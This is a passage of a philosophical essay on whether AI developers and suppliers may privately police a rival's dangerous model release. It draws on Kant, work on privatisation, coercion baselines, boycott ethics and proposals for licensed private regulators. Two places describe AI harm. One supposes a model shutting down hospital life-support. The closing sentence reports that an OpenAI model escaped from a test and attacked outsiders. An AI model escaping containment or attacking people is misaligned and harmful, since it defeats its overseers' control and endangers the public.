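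Kant's argument is most convincing where several rules would be reasonable and somebody has to pick one. One such question is how much risk of misuse to accept in return for a useful model, and the people who bear that risk have as much claim to answer it as the companies do. The argument is less convincing when the wrong is obvious. Ripstein accepts that a person who "disagrees" that murder is wrong raises no real question about anyone's rights. People need protection from him more than they need an authority to rule on the disagreement.

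### Private bodies that do public work

Kant was writing about people without a state, but several recent philosophers have used similar arguments against companies that do a state's work for it, such as firms that run prisons. If a company lacks the right to punish even with a government contract, a company without a contract has a still weaker claim to that right.

The legal scholars Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue in *Reclaiming the Public* (2024) that some acts lose their value unless public officials perform them. According to Volokh's critical review of the book, *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?* (2026), one of their main examples is punishment, which expresses a community's condemnation of a wrong and so must come from someone who speaks for the community. A cloud company that cut off D's computers for a month could hurt D as much as a court could, but it would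 be expressing only its own disapproval. Murphy (1969), in *A paradox in Locke's Theory of Natural Rights*, makes a related point against Locke's right to punish. A son cannot punish his father, however much he hurts him, because punishment requires authority over the person punished. D's rivals are its equals, so on this view they cannot punish it either.

Dorfman and Harel argue that good intentions do not make a private person an official. Most public tasks leave a great deal to discretion, and there is no ready-made public opinion for a volunteer to consult. On their account, officials must belong to a group that works out what the public interest requires, and the group must remain open to direction from politicians, through whom citizens have some share in what the officials do.

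Volokh doubts that anybody can act in the name of millions of people who disagree with one another. He also points out that juries punish people without taking direction from politicians, and that Dorfman and Harel themselves accept independent agencies whose members politicians cannot direct. The law also lets private people use force, for example to defend themselves or to detain a suspected shoplifter. A government worried about a contractor's conduct can write public duties into the contract. Dorfman and Harel concede that a private firm's employees could count as public officials if they gave up the firm's purposes and deferred to the state, though they call the case "fantastic".

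These are good objections to a general ban on privatisation, but they give little support to developers who want to police D. If nobody can represent everyone, states have less authority than they claim, but that does not give companies any. Shopkeepers may detain thieves because the law allows it, and they answer to a court if they detain the wrong person. Writing public duties into a contract requires a government that is party to the contract and will enforce it against the company, and a group of developers acting alone has no such government.

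The political philosopher Chiara Cordelli stays closer to Kant. In *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, she treats legitimacy as a moral right and standing to impose decisions on others. She objects, in a passage that her critic Maffettone quotes, that large-scale privatisation makes people's rights depend on the "merely unilateral will of private actors". Maffettone suggests that applicants for a state benefit might have more power if they could choose among twenty firms to assess them than if they faced one government office. In *The Privatized State*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name, Cordelli (2024) answers that a choice of masters may help people escape abuse but still leaves them subject to a private will.

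She also thinks officials' reasons matter. In one of her examples, the public instructs lawmakers to create a thousand jobs. The lawmakers pass a law that does so, but only because wealthy donors have promised them favours, which the donors never deliver. The public gets what it asked for, yet the lawmakers have carried out the donors' will. A developer that finds D in breach because it wants D's customers would be open to the same objection, even if the finding is correct.

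Public officials may also fail to act for the public. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, a review of Cordelli's book, argues that government agencies face a similar problem when they make policy and need more democratic input to overcome it. An AI safety agency with wide discretion and little democratic control would have some of the same faults as a private enforcer.

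### Public authorship of AI rules

Developers already write rules that affect people who had no say in them. When a company decides what its model will refuse to discuss, for instance, the decision applies to hundreds of millions of users. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that such rules need public authorship, meaning that institutions people recognise as speaking for them should make and revise the rules.

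In his view, fair procedures inside a company cannot replace this. Meta, the owner of Facebook, set up an Oversight Board that resembles a court and publishes reasoned decisions on which posts the company should remove. The board may make Meta's decisions less arbitrary, but it does not justify Meta having so much power over public speech. A developers' tribunal that gave D a fair hearing would have the same weakness.

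Abiri's main proposal builds on Anthropic's practice of training its models to follow a written set of principles, which the company calls a constitution. He would have a public body adopt the principles, publish its reasons and revise the principles at set times. Legislatures or agencies could do this, perhaps with advice from panels of citizens who had heard evidence from several sides. Companies would still build the models, and auditors could check the models against the public text.

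Abiri's evidence concerns acceptance, which is what he means by "legitimacy". He cites research in China which found that people saw policies as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even when those policies censored online speech. But public authorship also answers Kant's question about who may make the rule, though it would not settle who may judge or punish a breach. If Congress wrote the standard for biological risk and left enforcement to D's competitors, D would still have to submit to their judgement.

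### What people may do before a state exists

Kant thought that people without a state have provisional rights, which hold in expectation of a public authority that can confirm them. If they had no rights at all, he argues in section 44, they would have nothing for a state to secure and no duty to create one. For example, someone who has settled on a piece of land may resist those who try to drive him off and will not join him under a common law.

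Ripstein reads this permission narrowly. People may use force to keep what they physically hold, because taking it from them would interfere with their bodies. They may not track down a thief later and take the thing back by force, since the thief could rightly resist. Two people who may each resist the other have no enforceable rights against each other. On this reading, a developer in a state of nature could guard its own computers but could not punish D.

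Cordelli applies the same idea to companies that already do public work, which cannot stop immediately without hurting the people who depend on them. They may carry on temporarily, as long as they are committed to ending the arrangement and handing their powers to the public. This permission does not make them fully legitimate, and it expires once a proper authority is in place.

Kant also allows anyone to compel people they cannot avoid dealing with to join them under a common authority. This right is much narrower than Locke's right to punish, because it lets people demand a shared judge but not act as the judge themselves. Developers in a true state of nature could insist that D submit to a court, provided that they submitted to it too.

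### Defending people in an emergency

Kant's view does not require people to wait for the police before stopping a murder. People have a right over their own bodies from birth, so they need no public permission to fight off an attacker. Defending a stranger seems justified on the same ground, since the defender only protects a right that the stranger already has. Even Dorfman and Harel limit their claim about war to wars fought for a state's own interests, and allow that anyone might fight a war to rescue people from atrocities.

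Suppose a model running on D's servers is shutting down a hospital's life-support machines, D does not answer the phone, and a rival could stop the attack by disabling the servers. The rival could plausibly claim to be defending the patients. But if D has released a model that might help someone make a weapon next year, no one is yet under attack, and the rival has time to warn the authorities. Some cases will fall in between, especially if a released model cannot be recalled and the danger cannot be undone.

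Honest people also make mistakes in emergencies. Ripstein notes that in a state of nature, two people may each believe the other is the attacker, and no one is entitled to say which is right. D might see the intrusion as the start of an attack and strike back. Within a state, a court can decide afterwards who was defending whom and order the other side to pay for the damage. The defence argument therefore supports a rival that acts openly, does no more than it must to stop the attack, keeps records and then reports itself. It does not support penalties once the danger has passed.

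### When a state could act and does not

The United States has courts, police and a legislature that could forbid D's release, so D's rivals cannot claim that no public authority exists. They might say that Congress has left a gap that somebody has to fill.

A Kantian has a strong reply. In a working legal system, as Ripstein puts it, "Every legal question has a legally authorized answer." If someone sues over a wrong that the law does not recognise, the court dismisses the case, and the dismissal is an answer. The lack of a safety statute is a gap in policy, but it does not suspend the rest of the law. If no law forbids D to release its model, D may release it, and the laws on property and computer intrusion still protect D's servers.

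General law may also impose more duties than people expect. In 2021 a Dutch court relied on an unwritten duty of care to order the oil company Shell to cut its carbon emissions by 45 per cent by 2030, although no statute set that figure. An appeal court removed the figure in 2024 but accepted that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions. The nonprofits asking a Californian court to halt the leading developers likewise want a public body to decide the question under general law.

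The respect owed to a state's inaction depends partly on its cause. A legislature that considers a strict rule and adopts a milder one has made a decision. Illinois, for example, chose to hold large developers to their own frameworks without setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Companies may adopt such a threshold for themselves, but if they used force to impose one on D, they would be overruling the legislature. A deadlocked Congress, by contrast, has not decided that D's release is acceptable. But the existing law still stands, and nobody has authorised D's competitors to change it.

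Lobbying could also undermine the legitimacy of the legislature's inaction. If lawmakers drop a safety bill to please donors in the AI industry, they have carried out a private will, by Cordelli's reasoning, and citizens have a serious complaint against them. But D's rivals are private too, so the legislature's failure to speak for the public does not mean that the rivals do.

President Trump's remark that the companies would be "policing each other" does not give them authority to enforce standards either. On Ripstein's reading of Kant, an executive that acts without a law authorizing it acts only on its own initiative, so it cannot pass on a power the legislature never gave it.

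This deference must have some limit. Kant thinks that states exist to secure people's rights, and a government that let companies expose its citizens to a high risk of death, and closed its courts to them, would have failed at that task. One could then argue that people were back in a state of nature with respect to this danger. Kant would probably have resisted this argument, since he denied that subjects may rebel even against an unjust ruler. The United States is far from that point, with courts hearing claims against developers and three states passing laws. A shared public authority is more plausibly missing between D and a developer in another country, since no court has authority over both. But the foreign developer is subject to its own state, and an American company that attacked it would also come into conflict with that state.

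### What D's rivals may do, and what they owe

Kant's view allows much of the response to D. D's board may halt the release because it is governing D's own conduct. The certifier may withdraw its certificate and tell everyone why, since Kant includes the freedom to communicate one's thoughts in the right that everyone has from birth. Kant's argument applies to a supplier that refuses to deal with D only if the refusal is coercion, which is a separate question. The rival has no right to disable D's systems, even if it is correct about D's test results, except to stop an attack that is under way or about to begin.

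D's consent can change the position. If D signs a contract that lets an outside panel fine it for a breach, and a court will enforce that contract, the panel has a power that D gave it under public law. In a state of nature, the same contract would be much weaker because nobody would have the authority to make D pay.

Any provisional permission that private enforcers have also obliges them to work towards a public authority that can take over from them and that will bind them as well as D. In practice, they would support laws that give a public body the power to set standards and judge breaches, and they would share their tests and evidence with it. Across borders, they would press governments to create a common body to hear disputes about dangerous models. They should also give up their own standards when a legislature adopts different ones, even if they think the new ones are worse.

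Companies may not welcome the duty to move toward a common authority, since policing an industry gives them influence over it. Cordelli warns that the more a government relies on private firms, the less able it becomes to supervise them, because it loses expert staff to better-paid jobs and stops gathering the information it needs to do the work itself. Private enforcement of AI standards could delay a public regulator in the same way, even if it made models safer. Kant permits private coercion only by people who are moving toward a common authority. A developer that lobbies against every binding safety law while imposing its own standards on rivals is trying to keep the power for itself, so it cannot rely on that permission.

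## The view that refusing to deal needs no special authority, and the democratic reply

Kant's ban on private coercion does not settle whether a supplier coerces D by refusing to deal with it. Nobody needs to hold public office to close an account, take back a statement that has become false, or shop elsewhere. If these refusals only exercise the refuser's own freedom, the ban does not cover them, and AI companies could do a good deal of enforcement without special authority.

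### The case for freedom to refuse

The argument is short:

1. Unless a contract or a law says otherwise, D has no right to another company's computers, chips, custom or good opinion.
2. A company that withholds something D had no right to leaves D with everything it is entitled to.
3. Coercion means forcing someone to comply, or threatening to leave them worse off than they are entitled to be.
4. So the refusal does not coerce D, and the company needs no authority for it.

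*Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract* (Mills and Saprai, 2018) describes the ordinary assumption behind this view. A market economy gives people freedom of contract and freedom from contract, the freedom not to make one. Customers may turn down a product because they dislike its price or brand, and it would be strange if they lost that freedom when their reason was that the maker endangers people.

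Forcing companies to deal with D would also be hard to defend. The cloud company would have to help run a model that it believes could help someone make a biological weapon, and the certifier would have to keep telling the public something it knew to be false. The argument also does not depend on Locke's claim that everyone may punish wrongdoers, so people who reject that claim can still accept the argument.

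But a right to do something does not always include a right to threaten it. A man may tell people about his neighbour's affair, and he may ask the neighbour for money, but he may not demand money for his silence. Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a blackmailer sells only his silence, so the victim would be no worse off if the blackmailer had never existed. D benefits from the cloud company's existence, so the company is not blackmailing D when it makes safeguards a condition of service. It would come much closer to blackmail if it threatened to publicise the failed test unless D handed over its customer list.

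### Threats, offers and baselines

A robber who says "your money or your life" makes a threat, and an employer who proposes to pay for work makes an offer. The usual way to tell them apart is to compare each proposal with a baseline, the situation the other person would be in without it. A threat would leave people worse off than the baseline if they refuse, while an offer would leave them better off if they accept and no worse off if they refuse.

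A cloud company that stops serving D without asking for anything makes neither a threat nor an offer. It may be imposing a sanction, but it is not trying to make D do anything. Coercion becomes an issue when the company tells D to install the safeguards or lose access to the company's computers. This is a threat if the baseline is last month, when D had access, but an offer to continue service if the baseline is what D has a right to once its contract runs out.

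Nozick's answer changed over time. His essay *Coercion* (1969) suggested that when what normally happens differs from what morality requires, the baseline is whichever the recipient of the proposal would prefer. In his example, a dealer who regularly sells drugs to an addict says he will now sell only if the addict beats someone up. The dealer should not be selling drugs at all, but the addict prefers the normal course, so the proposal is a threat. D is in a similar position if the cloud company should never have been helping it, and by this test the company is threatening D. According to *Coercive Wage Offers*, an article on whether capitalism coerces workers, the later Nozick set the baseline by people's prior rights alone. On that account, the company threatens D only if D has a right to the service.

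The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer, in a 1987 book also called *Coercion*, usually set the baseline by what people are morally entitled to. But according to *Notes to Coercion*, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that several baselines can be useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue. If D asks a court to cancel an agreement signed under pressure, the court needs to know whether the pressure was wrongful. A journalist who wants to know why D gave in so quickly would learn more by comparing D's position with its position the week before. Wertheimer's two-part test for cases like the one in court requires that the proposal be wrongful and that it leave the other person no reasonable alternative.

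If coercion is measured against a baseline of rights, D cannot show that the refusal is wrong by calling it coercive, because D must first show that it had a right to the service. The American economist and lawyer Robert Hale complained about this kind of circular reasoning long before Nozick wrote.

### Hale's argument that market power is coercive

Hale (1923) argued in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* that markets involve coercion. Property law forbids everyone except the owner to use a thing, even peacefully, and the owner may lift that ban on any terms. People pay five cents for a bag of peanuts because the law would otherwise keep the peanuts from them. Workers who own nothing need an owner's permission to eat any food, farm any land or use any machinery, so they have to work for some owner. They can pressure employers in turn by threatening to leave. Hale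 concluded that everyone's income depends on how much pressure they can exert and resist.

Hale tested the line between threats and promises with a driver who tells a pedestrian that he will take care to stop his car if she pays him a thousand dollars. Most people would call this a threat, though the driver proposes only to leave something undone. Hale thought this was because the driver has a duty to stop. But if "coercion" just means pressure that breaches a duty, calling something coercive cannot help to show that it is wrong. Hale preferred to use the word without moral judgement, writing that "to call an act coercive is not by any means to condemn it".

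Hale's argument weakens the claim that a refusal to deal is purely private. If D's engineers kept using the cloud company's machines after the contract ended, the company could ask a court to stop them, so its power over D comes partly from the state. But this does not show that the company should have kept serving D. In Hale's sense, D also coerces the cloud company when it threatens to take its business elsewhere, and a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. This concept of coercion is too broad to show which refusals are objectionable. That depends on facts like how much D stands to lose and what alternatives it has.

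| Response to D | Does D lose something it had a right to? | Is D worse off than in the normal course? | Does anyone coerce D in Hale's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Its board halts the release | No | Yes, by its own decision | No |
| (b) The certifier withdraws its certificate | No, if the certifier kept to the agreed procedure | Yes, if customers care | Yes, if it uses the certificate to press D |
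| (c) The cloud company ends the contract | Only if it breaks the contract | Yes, until D finds other computers | Yes, if it uses the service to press D |
| (d) Suppliers and rivals refuse together | Disputed, and partly a matter for competition law | Yes, perhaps with no way out | Yes, if they demand a change |
| (e) A rival disables D's systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### What D can consent to

A contract can settle in advance what D is entitled to. Suppose D's agreement with the cloud company allows the company to suspend service if D releases a model that fails a test named in D's own framework. D then has little to complain about if the company suspends service, because D accepted that risk in return for the use of the computers. Similarly, when D applied for a certificate, it agreed that the certifier could withdraw it.

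Consent covers only what D agreed to, and it matters morally only if D understood the terms and could have refused them without undue hardship. If the contract allows suspension for "irresponsible" conduct, D has accepted the company's judgement rather than a definite standard. D can still object if the company ignores the same conduct by other customers. D's consent also counts for less if every large cloud company insists on the same clause.

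A supplier that wants a dependable sanction would do better to reserve a right to suspend service than to write a $100 million fine into the contract. American courts usually refuse to enforce a term that fixes a payment far above the likely loss, because they regard it as a penalty.

If the contract has no suitable clause, a cloud company that leaves early breaks its promise. Mills and Saprai defend a qualified legal right to break a contract for reasons of conscience, when a supplier or customer learns after signing that the other party behaves in a morally objectionable way. They base this right on the integrity of the party that leaves, which is at stake even if D finds other computers the next day. They do not make the right depend on whether the refusal will work. Suppliers can seldom predict that, and if the right depended on success, each supplier's permission would depend on what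 the others did.

That reasoning fits an individual or a small firm better than a cloud company with thousands of shareholders. It also supports refusing to deal with D more than it supports using the refusal to control D. A company that won't help with a dangerous release may be protecting its conscience, but it can't claim that if it offers to resume dealing once D also drops an unrelated product.

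### When D has nowhere else to go

Mills and Saprai observe that boycotts differ from blockades because people who stop buying cannot stop others from buying. This is less true of AI suppliers than of shoppers. Nvidia is the largest supplier of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial source of the machines that print their finest patterns. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's cloud computing. Refusals also take effect at different speeds. A cloud company can cut off D's access in an afternoon, while a chipmaker's refusal leaves D with the chips it already has and hurts D only when it needs more.

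Some defenders of free markets accept that a lack of alternatives can matter. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote, in a passage quoted in *Hayek's Conception of Freedom*, that a supplier's conditions are coercion only if its services are crucial to the other person's existence or to what that person most values. He thought such cases would be rare. An article in Mises Daily, a libertarian publication, objects that Hayek stretched the word "coercion" to cover non-violent conduct such as nagging, even though a nagged spouse is free to leave. D is not free in that way if only one company can supply what it needs, although it could leave the AI business altogether.

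Nozick also made an exception for the owner of the only waterhole left in a desert, who may not charge whatever they like. But a researcher who invents a drug may refuse to sell it, because the refusal leaves others no worse off than if the drug did not exist. A chip designer is more like the researcher, while a company that had bought up every available data centre would be more like the waterhole's owner.

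D can install the safeguards, an alternative that a thirsty traveller lacks. If the cloud company asks for nothing more and the test was right, D loses some months of revenue from one product. If the company demands that D never train a larger model, agreeing could end D's business. On Wertheimer's test, a lack of other suppliers does not make a justified demand coercive, but it can make a wrongful demand impossible to resist. It also makes mistakes harder to escape. Suppliers may have a motive for such mistakes, because Google, Microsoft and Amazon develop their own AI models and might gain D's customers.

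A collective refusal can trap D even in a market with many sellers, and the argument from freedom is weaker here than it looks. Each company may decline to serve D, but companies that agree to refuse together also restrict one another's freedom to deal, because each promises not to serve D even if it later changes its mind. The members' consent may justify that restriction among themselves, but D is not a party to their agreement.

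A refusal that does not coerce D may still punish it. Radzik, in *The Ethics of Social Punishment*, counts boycotts among the informal punishments that ordinary people use, and thinks their proper aim is to press wrongdoers to make amends. She holds that whether they are permissible depends partly on whether the punisher has the authority to punish. Zaibert (2022) would drop that requirement for punishment outside the state. He seems right about a woman who stops speaking to a friend who lied to her. The requirement is more plausible for a company that can shut another down. If Radzik is right about the aim, the cloud company should at least take D back once D has made amends.

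### Hussain's charge of vigilantism

A freedom to refuse for any reason serves bad causes as well as good ones. *Is Ethical Consumerism a Form of Vigilante Justice?*, a notice from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, raises the possibility that if customers may press companies to treat animals better, they might also press pharmacies to stop stocking the morning-after pill, or Wal-Mart to stop selling books they find offensive.

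In *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012), the philosopher Waheed Hussain argues that people who use market power to change how others behave can be vigilantes even if they break no law. In his view, the way a society changes matters as well as the result. If a rich man bribes politicians to spend more on healthcare for the poor, the new policy may be an improvement, but he had no right to bring it about through bribery. Hussain also rejects what he calls common good anarchism, the view that anyone may use bargaining power to stop conduct they think harms the common good. Common good anarchism is close to Locke's view, except that people refuse to buy instead of punishing.

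Hassoun (2018), in *Consumption and Social Change*, lists the values that Hussain thinks unrestricted market pressure endangers: basic liberties, political equality, democratic deliberation, justified coercion, and keeping political conflict out of everyday dealings. An example concerning political equality comes from 1975, when Mexico voted for a United Nations resolution that called Zionism a form of racism and Jewish Americans responded with a large tourist boycott. Matsuo (2023), in *倫理的消費はリベラル・デモクラシーの脅威か?* ("Is ethical consumption a threat to liberal democracy?"), explains that Palestinians had too little money to put similar pressure on other governments.

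Hussain's point about justified coercion recalls Hale. The state enforces the property rights that give buyers their power, so Hussain thinks buyers who use that power to change society owe other citizens a public justification. Hodgson, writing about Hussain's later book *Living with the Invisible Hand*, thinks Hussain's criticism of markets would be stronger if it focused on the need to justify the powers that markets create.

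Hussain does not forbid all such pressure. People who want to change society through the market should behave like a committee preparing a law for their fellow citizens to consider. Fink and Schubert, in *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, quote the six conditions he sets, which come to this:

1. The pressure deprives nobody of their basic liberties.
2. It aims at significant progress on an agenda based on a reasonable view of the common good.
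3. Lawmakers have not already addressed the issue through formal democratic means.
4. The process that guides the pressure is suitably representative and deliberative.
5. That process produces standards and arguments that could be the basis of future legislation.
6. The effort as a whole aims to raise awareness of the issue and, if necessary, to put it before the legislature.

Hussain exempts people who choose products for price and quality from these conditions, because he thinks such choices are essential to the great gains that markets bring. He also makes an exception for injustices so grave that formal politics loses its priority, such as apartheid.

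### The cloud company under Hussain's conditions

Hussain wrote about shoppers, but his reasons apply more strongly to a cloud company, which has far more market power than any shopper. Suppose the company's executives decide in private to end D's contract, with proper notice and a promise to restore service once the safeguards are ready.

The company probably meets the condition on basic liberties. D loses the use of some computers, but its staff can still speak, publish and organise, and its users can turn to other models. The answer would change if the company used the same power to make D's models avoid criticising a political party.

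It also meets the common-good condition if its purpose is to prevent a biological attack. It fails that condition if the executives mainly want to win D's customers for their own model, even if they quote D's framework in the letter.

The condition about settled democratic decisions is harder to apply. The company seems to meet it at the federal level, since Congress has not acted. But from 2028 the Illinois law will require large developers to follow their own frameworks. Read literally, Hussain's condition might then bar the company from pressing D on the matter at all, even to do what the law requires. On a more sensible reading, it would forbid only pressure that conflicts with the legislature's decision.

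The company clearly fails the condition on representation and deliberation. Nobody at the meeting speaks for D, for smaller developers or for the people an attack might kill. The company could set up a council with seats for all of them, as the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, includes both logging companies and environmental groups. Hassoun reports that critics complain the logging companies' votes weaken forest protection. A council that gave D and its allies a large share of the votes might weaken AI standards in the same way. Any council would also need time to deliberate, and D's model would already be on sale.

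As described, the company also fails the conditions about legislation. Lawmakers cannot use a confidential letter to D, and the executives do not plan to seek a law. These failures are easier to repair. The company could publish its standard, evidence and reasons, and ask Congress to adopt a general rule. Repeating D's threshold would not be enough, because a law would need a threshold that also suited other developers.

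So the company probably meets two of the six conditions, arguably meets the one about settled democratic decisions, and fails the other three. Hussain would not allow the company to cut off D in order to change D's conduct, even though the contract lets it leave.

His conditions are stricter when pressure crosses a border. Hassoun explains that, on his account, British consumers who refuse goods from the Philippines over labour conditions may insist only on standards that the Philippines or international bodies have adopted democratically, not on British ones. An American chipmaker would likewise have to respect the democratic institutions of a foreign developer's country. That requirement gives little guidance if the country is not a democracy, and there is no binding international safety standard to apply instead.

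### Replies to Hussain

MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, defend what they call market vigilantism, and Matsuo sets out their arguments in detail. They reject the comparison with bribery because a boycott, unlike a bribe, does not corrupt a public decision. They also argue that consumers who ask a company to do more than the legal minimum are not overturning the law. Large companies already influence politics through lobbying, donations and advertising, and consumers often act together to resist that influence. On this view, Hussain's rules would restrain consumers without reducing the companies' power.

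This is a good defence of customers who boycott D, but a weaker one of the cloud company, which has lobbyists of its own. If it disciplines D, power passes from one big business to another. The defence would be stronger if D had spent heavily to defeat a safety bill, since D would then be partly responsible for the lack of a law. Even then, a boycott by hospitals or universities would be a more convincing check on D than a refusal by a supplier that sells competing models.

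MacDonald and Barry also object to the conditions themselves. Legislatures return to difficult issues repeatedly, so it is seldom clear when they have "addressed" one. Some worthwhile changes also do not belong in a statute. Matsuo gives the example of campaigners against sexist advertising who oppose a legal ban because they value free speech. A cloud company might similarly want D to pass a test that will be out of date in six months, without wanting Congress to write that test into law.

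They do set limits. They say people should question the information behind a boycott, look for more if it is easy to get, and hold back if they lack reasonable grounds. People should also stay alert to differences in power between themselves and those they hope to influence. The cloud company would at least have to ask D for its test results before acting.

Hassoun argues that people's duties depend on the institutions they live under. If those institutions are just, people may generally buy or refuse to buy as they like within the rules, because the institutions can correct any unfairness. If the institutions are unjust, individuals face more moral constraints, but within those constraints they may promote good changes even if those changes are not democratic. She rejects Hussain's demand for a public justification. In her view, the state must justify enforcing property rights, but owners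 need not justify each use of those rights.

On her account, when institutions fall short, a refusal has to bring about a real improvement, and good intentions are not enough. She compares two groups that monitor clothing factories. The Workers' Rights Consortium supports higher standards without being especially democratic. The Fair Labor Association consults companies more, but critics say it weakens workers' campaigns. If the critics are right, consumers should not support it, however inclusive it is.

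If the failed test was accurate and D has no other source of computers, cutting it off could be a real improvement. If the test was wrong, or D moves the same model to a careless supplier, the refusal may achieve nothing or do harm. The cloud company cannot know the outcome beforehand, so Hassoun's standard is more useful for judging its decision afterwards than for making it. In reply to a similar worry, she says that people also make mistakes under democratic rules, and that scientific study may help more than deliberation. This reply is persuasive about whether a model can help make a weapon, but less so about how much risk the public should accept, which no test can settle.

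Fink and Schubert challenge the distinction between ethical and ordinary buying. They find two premises in Hussain's argument, that practices which cause significant social change must meet democratic requirements, and that practices essential to large Pareto improvements (changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off) are exempt. Buying for price and quality causes significant social change, by creating new towns and kinds of work, and is also essential to large Pareto improvements, through gains from trade. Under these premises, the same shopper is therefore both subject to the requirements and exempt from them. Ethical buying can also fit both premises, for example by reducing pollution.

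They argue that Hussain's reliance on motive has another odd result. A buyer who violates the conditions while pursuing an ethical goal could stop violating them by disregarding other people's interests and shopping only for the best price. Likewise, a cloud company would have to meet six conditions if it dropped D for the sake of public safety, but none if it dropped D because another customer paid more, even though D's loss would be the same. The company's lawyers could easily describe a safety decision as a commercial one.

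This objection defeats a rule based on motive alone, but a related distinction still holds. A customer who haggles wants better terms for herself, while a cloud company that demands safeguards wants to change how D treats everyone else. D can fairly ask why the company gets to decide that, whatever its motive. The company's demand and the power behind it are therefore the reason to ask for a public justification.

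Fink and Schubert think protecting people's basic rights from the effects of market power is first of all the state's job, for example through unemployment insurance. Buyers acquire a duty to observe the democratic requirements only when the state fails to provide this protection. The United States has courts and bankruptcy law to protect D and its staff from the worst effects of a lost contract, so on this view the cloud company would owe D less than Hussain claims. It might owe more to a foreign developer in a country with weaker institutions.

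Matsuo proposes a middle position called restrained vigilantism. It keeps Hussain's concern for basic liberties and the common good. Under it, people should contribute to public debate but need not aim at legislation. It adds that they should publish their aims and evidence, keep any harm in proportion to the wrong, and take reasonable care to protect third parties. This suits the cloud company better than the full set of six conditions, because the company could act in time and would still have to explain itself. It also implies that if hospitals rely on D's older, safer models, the company should stop hosting the new model and leave the others running.

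## The case for private regulators, and what a state licence would add

A cloud company could meet all of Matsuo's conditions and still be a poor judge of whether D's model can help someone make a biological weapon, because its business is renting out computers. Several writers on AI policy would leave that judgement to specialist private bodies, mainly because they think governments would be worse at setting and enforcing safety standards. Some would rely on standards that developers adopt voluntarily. Others want the state to license private regulators, which would affect both who has the right to enforce standards and how well they are enforced.

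### Voluntary standards as a second best

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary standards, which companies, academics and civil-society groups typically agree on in a standards organisation. Developers then choose whether to adopt them.

Mueller and Yoo first imagine an ideal regime that is democratic, expert, quick to adapt and cheap to enforce. They think no real institution could be all of these, because some of the qualities conflict. Democratic procedures take time, and detailed rules give developers clear guidance but soon go out of date. The people who understand the technology best often have interests that differ from the public's, while those who represent the public often lack the technical knowledge to write good rules. Private standards, they argue, should therefore be compared with existing government regulation, such as the EU AI Act and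 the new state laws, rather than rejected for falling short of the ideal.

Mueller and Yoo, on balance, favour private standards. The people who write them work close to the technology and can revise them quickly, several versions can compete until users find out which works best, and a standard can apply in any country whose companies adopt it. One of their examples is the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has long written the internet's core protocols. It has no headquarters or formal membership, and it does most of its work on mailing lists that anyone may join. Mueller and Yoo concede that standards do not bind anyone, that industry may capture the process and that the process may lack democratic input. They believe careful design and some government support can limit these problems.

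The success of private internet standards is weaker evidence about safety standards than it looks, because internet protocols largely enforce themselves. A company that ignores them ends up with a product that cannot connect to anything. By contrast, D's model works just as well without its safeguards, and some customers may prefer it that way. Somebody therefore has to check whether D complies and act if it does not. The developers that most need a safety standard also have the least reason to adopt one. Mueller and Yoo give good reasons to let private experts write the technical tests, but much weaker reasons to think D would follow them.

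### A market in regulators

Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, share the complaint that governments are too slow, too poor in expertise and confined to their own territory. As a sign of the imbalance, they note that Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the whole budget of the US National Science Foundation was about $6 billion. But they reject self-regulation as the answer, because it leaves power with companies that have a conflict of interest and do not answer formally to the public. (Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when he wrote this with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and he later co-founded Anthropic.)

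Their alternative, a regulatory market, would work as follows:

1. A government decides what outcomes regulation must achieve.
2. It licenses private organisations, which may be charities or businesses, to achieve them.
3. Every developer the law covers must buy regulation from one of these organisations. It may choose which, and it may switch.
4. The private regulator writes the detailed requirements, monitors the developer and penalises violations.
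5. The government supervises the regulators and holds them to the outcomes it set.

Clark and Hadfield expect competition to attract money and talent that a public agency could not, and to reward regulators that find better methods, including methods that use AI. They also suggest that industry could start such a system voluntarily, before governments take over supervision. Kant's provisional permission would cover a voluntary start like this if the industry really meant to hand over control to governments.

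D could not opt out of a regulatory market. If it released its model without safeguards, its regulator could penalise it using a government-granted power that D's rivals do not have.

The difficulty is checking outcomes. Clark and Hadfield give the example of commercial drones, where a government could count accidents and see which regulator's clients had the fewest. It cannot compare regulators by counting biological attacks, since one attack might be the disaster the system was meant to prevent. The government would have to judge a regulator by its methods, which takes much of the expertise that governments are said to lack.

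### Ball's bargain with developers

Dean Ball, then a fellow at several American policy organisations, would make the system voluntary and pay developers to join it with legal protection. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the bargain:

1. A legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies with technical credibility and independence from the industry.
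2. A developer may seek certification from one of these bodies, which publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer once a year.
3. While it holds the certificate, the developer is immune from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation over wrongful injury) when somebody else misuses its model to cause harm.
4. The immunity does not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.
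5. The commission reviews the private bodies regularly and can revoke the licence of one that has been negligent.

Ball defends the immunity by comparing AI with other technologies on which nearly everything else depends. Thousands of people cheated by a telephone fraudster cannot sue the phone company. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives the drinker human intelligence, and asks whether the person who sells the water should pay for everything that anyone later does with it. He also thinks courts are bad at setting standards for AI, because judges and juries with no expertise would write the first rules in whatever order cases reached them. And only about half the money defendants pay in tort cases goes to the victims.

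Even with the immunity, victims could still sue if a developer's own model escaped from a test and attacked outsiders, as OpenAI's did in July.

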